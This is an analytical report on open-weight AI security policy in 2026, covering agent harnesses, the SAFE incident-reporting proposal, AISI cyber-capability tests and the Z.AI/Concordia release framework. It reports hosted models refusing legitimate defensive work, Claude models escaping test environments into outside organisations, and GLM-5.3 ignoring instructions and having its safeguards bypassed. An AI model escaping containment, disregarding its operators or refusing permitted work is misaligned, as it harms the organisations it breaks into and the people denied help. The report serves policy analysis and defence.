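In an agent that books hotels, for example, one method might search for rooms, another might pay for them, and a field might store the user's budget. The method that pays could require a number and a booking reference, so that the program rejects a call containing only free-form text. Colleagues can review every change to the agent line by line, run automatic tests on it, and trace its steps after something goes wrong.

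NOOA also shows the model a short preview of a large document or table and lets it work on the original by writing Python code, whereas many harnesses paste the whole thing into the prompt. Partly because of this design, NOOA matched or beat other harnesses on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, with about half as many tokens.

Kerravala gave figures for accuracy and cost but none for safety, such as how many faults developers caught because they had used NOOA. An agent that acts by writing code needs tight limits on what the code can reach, since an attacker who hijacked the agent could make it write something harmful. OpenShell is meant to set such limits. Together, NOOA and OpenShell are promising for a careful company, but a hostile user can build an equally well-organised agent to attack people.

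### The SAFE guidelines

SAFE stands for Shared AI Findings Exchange. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on 4 August. Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE, which would notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across reports, and publish recommendations. It might also publish tests and detection rules that others could use directly. The drafters compared SAFE with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in aviation report problems in confidence so that the industry can learn from them.

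July's events support the idea, because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find a problem it had missed for months. Anthropic checked its records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, as early as April. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, described both companies' discoveries in its newsletter, *AISN #78*.

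The drafters wanted SAFE to cover open and proprietary systems equally, and to be neutral so that no single vendor controlled its findings. But participation would be voluntary, and SAFE would emphasise learning over blame or enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that best illustrate the need for SAFE, did not belong to the Alliance. Reports would also come mainly from organisations with a reputation to protect. A hostile user would not report an attack, although the victim might.

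### Whether defenders need open models

The argument from defence is that attackers already use advanced AI and ignore its rules of use, so defenders need AI of similar ability. On this argument, defenders need open models because closed models sometimes refuse legitimate defensive work, and using them means sending sensitive data to another company. A law that restricted open models would therefore weaken defenders.

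Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for the step about refusals. The company was well known and had an urgent, legitimate need, but the hosted models it tried still refused to help. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* attributes the refusals partly to the Trump administration, which had made limits on hacking ability a condition of releasing American models.

Closed developers can relax those limits for people they trust. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models' security skills, and it admitted Hugging Face after the incident. If such a programme worked quickly and covered small companies too, it would remove much of the problem with refusals. It would not help a company that had not applied before an attack began, and a hospital or bank that cannot send its data outside would still clearly be better off with a model on its own machines.

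The incident is a stronger argument for keeping existing open models available than for releasing every future one. GLM-5.2 was already public and was good enough to analyse the log. A law that barred American companies from using Chinese models would have taken it away from the defender without affecting the attacker. Publishing a much more capable model next year might not help defenders on balance, because it might improve attacks more than it improves log analysis.

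More capable models also help defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the volunteers and companies behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The NCSC's figures did not separate open from closed models, so they support AI for defence in general. A patch also protects only the organisations that install it.

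### What attackers gain from open models

Before the public learned that OpenAI was responsible for the incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring how far open models lagged in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained how AISI had estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from beginner to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second was a simulated company network, in which the model had to carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on one such network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost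 seven months older. AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders.

Open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. AISI's researchers had not tried hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the real capability gap may be slightly smaller.

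AISI regarded the months-long gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar hacking ability becomes available without the same safeguards. This complicates the Alliance's argument, because it means the lead of closed models helps defenders. If open models caught up completely, defenders without access to closed ones would gain better tools, but nobody would have a head start. But the head start helps little if the closed models refuse to do the work, as they did for Hugging Face.

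In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, they would match these two between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

By November there was direct evidence that attackers were using open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen this rise since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers gave attackers access to hosted models as well. The agency did not say how many attacks relied on open models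 and how many on resellers.

The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained speed, scale and persistence more than new abilities. In Martin's summary of its message, AI was not making established security practices obsolete, but it left organisations that neglected the basics less margin for error. The marginal risk from open models was therefore mostly that attacks took less money and effort. This still harms organisations that patch slowly, because attackers can pursue targets that were once not worth the effort. The NCSC's account also suggests that many victims lacked ordinary maintenance, which a more capable open model would not necessarily provide.

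The frameworks used in these attacks were originally red-teaming tools made for defenders, which is awkward for the Alliance. Several of its members publish tools that find flaws in software, and attackers can download those as easily as defenders can, so calling a free scanner defensive does not ensure that it favours defence. However, the framework that attracted the most attention in November was not among the Alliance's listed contributions, and withholding every such tool would hurt defenders.

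On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no flaw planted in it. It also reported that the NCSC had told organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one with similar abilities could be free to download between April and July 2027.

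### Anthropic's reply

On the day the Alliance launched, Anthropic published its chief executive Dario Amodei's reply to the open letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He saw no safety benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

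Amodei did want three other measures: tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He added that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

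He accepted much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

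The Center for AI Safety made a similar argument in its newsletter, writing that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders. It gave the example of a model that might help develop a vaccine after someone released a deadly pathogen, but too late to prevent many deaths. The Center was responding to the open letter and did not assess the Alliance or its tools. It saw the break-in mainly as a warning about closed models, which had escaped their developers' control, and thought more escapes were likely unless AI development slowed.

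The biological example shows a limit of the argument from defence, because nobody can patch human bodies the way a software company can fix a flaw within hours and send the repair to millions of machines. The Alliance's founding statement was about cybersecurity, where its case is strongest. The letter's signatories went further and said openness might be one of the most important paths to AI safety, which is a broader claim than Hugging Face's log analysis supports.

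### Whether mandatory testing would restrict open weights

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. He rejected the idea that distillation is theft, comparing distillation to learning from other people's work. He argued that restricting open models would leave the wider software industry to build on foreign ones.

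This objection has some force. Amodei wrote that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow, and that many of those companies publish their weights. Restricting distillation and chip sales would therefore tend to weaken the best open models, even though his target was the Chinese state and he considered the open weights far less relevant.

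Testing could have a similar effect. Suppose a regulator finds that a model can seriously help with cyberattacks. A developer that hosts the model can monitor use, apply filters and close accounts, while one that publishes the weights must rely on safeguards that someone might remove. If the test takes this difference into account, some models will be acceptable as hosted products but not as downloads, so a rule that treats both kinds of developer alike would still restrict open weights for the most capable models. California's SB 1047 had raised the same difficulty.

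That does not make the rule unfair, because the difference in outcome would reflect a difference in risk, and developers of weaker models would be free to publish. Amodei's proposal would also allow an open model to pass, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open weights safer. But he did not say what result should block a release or who should decide, and those details would determine whether testing served as a safety check or as a ban on capable open models.

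Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules protect the largest companies from competition. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. Supporters of open models have money at stake too. Axios pointed out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

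### Governance and results by December 2026

Computer security professionals were the first to criticize the Alliance. Muncaster (2026) collected several of their criticisms the day after the launch in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, wanted the major frontier developers to take part and the industry to agree on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. He suggested that defensive tools could become part of the problem without better governance.

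Gene Moody of the security company Action1 repeated an objection that critics had made since 2023. He said that once someone runs a model on a private machine, its safety controls are just more software, which that person can change, remove or replace. He was criticizing the Alliance specifically, as well as open weights in general. His objection is correct for OpenShell and Shieldstral, which depend on whoever runs the agent, but it does not apply to tools that protect the systems under attack.

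John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, thought that many new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments stepped in. Platformer wrote more bluntly that the Alliance "should mostly be seen as a lobbying effort". There is evidence for this in the founding statement, where NVIDIA urged policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposed blanket restrictions on the most advanced ones. The earlier AI Alliance had at least put its research and lobbying into separate organisations.

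Nvidia's two announcements also describe no board, voting rules or standard that a member's tool must meet. The SAFE draft is better here because it calls for independent governance that represents the whole field, though whether that happens depends on how the working group develops. No final version of the guidelines seems to have appeared by early December.

The Open Secure AI Alliance had more to show in its first weeks than the AI Alliance had after its first year. NOOA was available on GitHub at the launch, and members offered more than a dozen other free tools by 4 August. Many of these already existed, and SPIFFE, Safetensors and Garak are years older than the Alliance. So far, the Alliance has catalogued and publicized such tools more than it has developed them. It does not appear to have published figures on how many companies adopted a tool because of it, or on how many attacks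 the tools prevented.

The Alliance also set no conditions for releasing weights. Nvidia wrote that openness should come with strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation, but members could join without promising to run a worst-case test or to withhold a model that failed one. SpaceXAI's listed contributions included a coding agent and a plan to publish the weights of its Grok models.

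## The framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI, November 2026

The Open Secure AI Alliance set no conditions for releasing weights, and Z.AI, whose GLM-5.2 had helped Hugging Face, was not a member. In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, proposed some conditions in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide to deciding whether and how to release a leading model's weights. The two organisations accept critics' point from 2023 that a developer can neither take back a release nor control how people use it. They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, but they let each developer decide how much lower.

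### Who wrote it and who commented

Five people from Concordia and three from Z.AI wrote the framework. Z.AI grew out of research at Tsinghua University and has an interest in rules that let it keep publishing. Concordia calls itself an independent social enterprise. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a platform Concordia runs to track dangerous capabilities in models from 15 developers.

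Six people gave feedback. The most notable is Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance* and led the 2026 review of unsolved technical problems with open weights. He and Concordia's Brian Tse had earlier been among the many co-authors of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Two other commenters, Gabriel Wagner and Kwan Yee Ng, had written a report for Concordia, so they were not clearly outsiders. All six are named in the acknowledgements, but their opinions of the result are not included, so their names do not amount to an endorsement.

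### Why an open model should meet a lower threshold

The framework is a companion to a broader one by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. Many of the measures in the broader framework rely on the developer being able to restrict access, watch how people use the model, or withdraw it. Z.AI and Concordia went through that broader framework stage by stage, looking for measures that fail once the weights are public.

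They judge risk along four dimensions. The first three come from the 2025 version of the broader framework, which Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had applied to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, for what purpose, and under what rules and supervision.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from a criminal to a careless operator or a fault in the model.
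- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through fast software repairs or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds the society's resilience, so the same model could be acceptable one year and unacceptable another.

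Z.AI and Concordia divide threat sources into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources like those of an AI company. A hosted service can refuse some of these groups, but all of them can get a public download. A professional team can also strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. In 2023 Seger and colleagues were somewhat reassured that fine-tuning required expertise, but one person with that expertise can publish a modified model for others to use.

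The case for a lower threshold follows from what a host can do. An invented calculation, which is not in the framework, shows the logic:

successful attacks = attempts × share the developer fails to stop × success rate

An open-weight model can do as much damage as a hosted one even if it helps attackers far less. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a hosted model for a serious attack. If the company stops 90% of them and 20% of the other 100 succeed, there are 20 successful attacks. If the company publishes the weights instead, it stops nobody, so a success rate of only 2% leads to the same number.

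The argument depends on how well hosts police their models. If the company had stopped only 10% of the attempts, the two thresholds would be almost the same. Z.AI and Concordia acknowledge that closed models have been misused too, and that customers can override safeguards through a hosted fine-tuning service. They suggest that developers might raise the thresholds for open models over time if outside researchers find and report threats quickly.

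### Green, yellow and red

A developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Widen access in stages, admit vetted researchers only, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
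| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone the release |

The yellow-zone rules differ most from the rules for closed models. A company that hosts a yellow-zone model can check customers' identities and filter their requests, but once it publishes the weights, others can run the model without those protections. A developer that discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone can only warn others and hope that hosting sites and defenders respond.

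The framework bases how thoroughly a developer should test an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for lower thresholds. When closed models improve, an open model falls further behind without becoming less dangerous, and its successor could qualify for lighter testing despite being stronger. Z.AI and Concordia AI partly guard against this by telling developers to review whether small increases in risk are adding up.

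### Applying it to an invented model

Heron is an invented open model whose developer is worried about hacking. On an imaginary test scored out of 100, Heron gets 52 in the form the company plans to release and 64 after the company's own staff fine-tune it for attacks. For hosted models, the company starts the yellow zone at 60 and the red zone at 75.

Those two lines already involve judgement. The framework's red lines are outcomes society should not accept, so the company has to decide which test score makes such an outcome likely, and then how far to lower the lines because Heron's weights will be public.

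| The company's choice | Yellow starts at | Red starts at | Heron as released (52) | Heron after hostile fine-tuning (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lines as for a hosted model | 60 | 75 | Green | Yellow |
| Lower both by 5 points | 55 | 70 | Green | Yellow |
| Lower both by 15 points | 45 | 60 | Yellow | Red |

Under the framework, the company should use the fine-tuned score, which rules out green in this example. But the framework gives no way to choose between lowering the lines by 5 points and by 15, and that choice determines whether Heron goes to vetted researchers or stays unpublished. The lines are lowered partly because attackers can fine-tune the model, and the score of 64 already reflects fine-tuning, so lowering them by the full amount might count the same danger twice. Some reduction is still reasonable because the company cannot close an attacker's account.

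Other parts of the assessment are even harder to measure. The company can find out what hardware Heron needs and survey how fast hospitals install software patches, but it has to guess how soon someone will publish a stripped copy, how many people will use that copy, and whether defenders will use Heron before attackers do. Z.AI and Concordia call for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, with no separate test for each. That is probably realistic given the evidence, but two honest companies could assign the same model to different zones, and a company eager to publish could defend a lenient choice.

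### What it concedes about guard models

Z.AI and Concordia agree with a 2025 assessment by the UK AI Security Institute, which they cite, that anyone with the weights can easily disable guard models, but that guard models still help against accidents and unskilled misuse. They name Qwen3Guard as an example of good practice. Alibaba published this safety classifier with its weights, test data and a technical report.

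Because fine-tuning can also undo safety training, the framework relies mostly on steps before release, including filtering training data and running worst-case tests. Z.AI and Concordia also want the sites that distribute models to take over identity checks and some monitoring. They admit this has limits, because licence restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

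Z.AI and Concordia AI give GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more training. Z.AI reported in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability had developed faster than the company expected.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in Z.AI's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
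| Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the company had not intended so large a gain in exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* on DeepLearning.AI's site. Moonshot took the opposite course with Kimi K3.1 Pro two months later.

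Z.AI held the weights back for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its protections. A Concordia researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety for such a delay. According to the framework, Z.AI gave access first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and API customers, and released the weights last. Accounts from August differ on how strict the first stage was. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described a limited release to trusted partners, but the DeepLearning.AI account listed subscription and API prices before the weights were out.

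The GLM-5.3 weights went public on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than 10 billion dollars in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The requirement does not cover a hostile user running a private copy.

Z.AI described three protections in August. Two were systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. A hostile user can leave those systems out. The third was training the model to refuse malicious tasks, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, and found that the same techniques failed against its own safeguarded models.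 They also accepted that GLM-5.3 could help defenders.

Outside assessments came too late to affect the decision. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its findings on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. In late October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. No openly available model had done better in Irregular's tests.

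The framework reserves full publication for models in the green zone, where even maliciously fine-tuned versions pose an acceptable risk. Z.AI and Concordia do not say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in. The model card contains benchmark scores but no results from the two weeks of safety tests, so outsiders cannot check whether the model qualified. The example shows that a developer can delay a release for safety reasons, but it does not show that the delay changed the weights.

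Z.AI could also defend the release by pointing to GLM-5.3's capabilities and hardware requirements. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the model about where the best closed models had been half a year earlier, which suggests that the release added limited risk, although those closed models came with monitoring. Hardware is also a barrier, since Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, put the minimum at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has.

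Z.AI's models also helped defenders. 吕 (2026) reported in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that Z.AI and more than ten security teams had used the models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and were submitting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases so that developers could repair them. But Z.AI obtained this benefit through controlled testing, before it published GLM-5.3's weights.

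### No numbers, no obligations and no loss of control

The framework takes its red lines from the broader document and sets no numerical thresholds, whereas Meta's rules include at least some numbers that outsiders can hold the company to. The framework is also not binding. Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend procedures and invite others to build on them, but Z.AI does not promise to follow them for its next model or to publish the zone it chooses.

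Z.AI and Concordia AI also leave loss of control out of their list of risks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and people cannot stop it. They exclude it because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open weights make this danger worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

This is a fair reading of the evidence so far. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne. That shows a fault in the model, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights made the fault more dangerous.

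Open weights could plausibly make loss of control harder to stop. A company that discovers dangerous behaviour in a hosted model can switch the model off, while copies of an open model keep running until each operator acts. Z.AI and Concordia AI describe this problem for ordinary flaws. Waiting for evidence is also riskier with open weights than with most technologies, because a developer who learns of the danger later cannot withdraw the model. The red lines they adopt cover loss of control, so a developer would still have to hold back a model that crossed one, but the framework does not advise developers on how openness should change the assessment.

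### The tiered proposal in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, had proposed something similar in *Beyond the Binary*. They argued that a model should become more open only as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Most models could remain free to download. For a model that crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggested letting only verified researchers download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive records. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

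Z.AI and Concordia also list controlled downloads for approved users as an option. This option leaves both proposals vulnerable, because one leak makes the weights public, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A sandbox avoids this problem but prevents some research that needs the weights themselves.

The bigger difference is over who sets the thresholds and tests. Özcan and colleagues wanted public AI safety institutes to lead that work, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They pointed out that in 2025 Anthropic had warned of a possible weapons risk from its closed model Opus 4, while DeepSeek published a model with few restrictions even though it scored higher on general benchmarks. One company's caution achieves little if a rival applies a looser standard. Z.AI and Concordia accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model because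 they tolerate different amounts of risk. Their approach is easier to adopt because it needs no agreement between governments, but it keeps the inconsistency that Özcan and colleagues wanted to remove.

### Whether other Chinese developers will follow

It is too early to know how much influence the framework will have, but a leading Chinese developer's agreement that some weights should stay private is progress, because Chinese developers started well behind on published safety rules. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) named a safety framework for each of five American developers but none for Z.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including some from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

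Government pressure may matter more than the example. In September 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It is guidance, not law, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expected regulators to judge companies by it. The interviewer noted that the guidance also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. Z.AI and Concordia cite the committee's work, and a company that followed their procedure could show regulators that it had taken the guidance seriously.

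Z.AI has a further reason to show that it can release models responsibly. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. Z.AI's founder, Tang Jie, argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI took the opposite view in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He spoke in August, before the framework came out, but his reason bears on its fourth dimension. He said that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.
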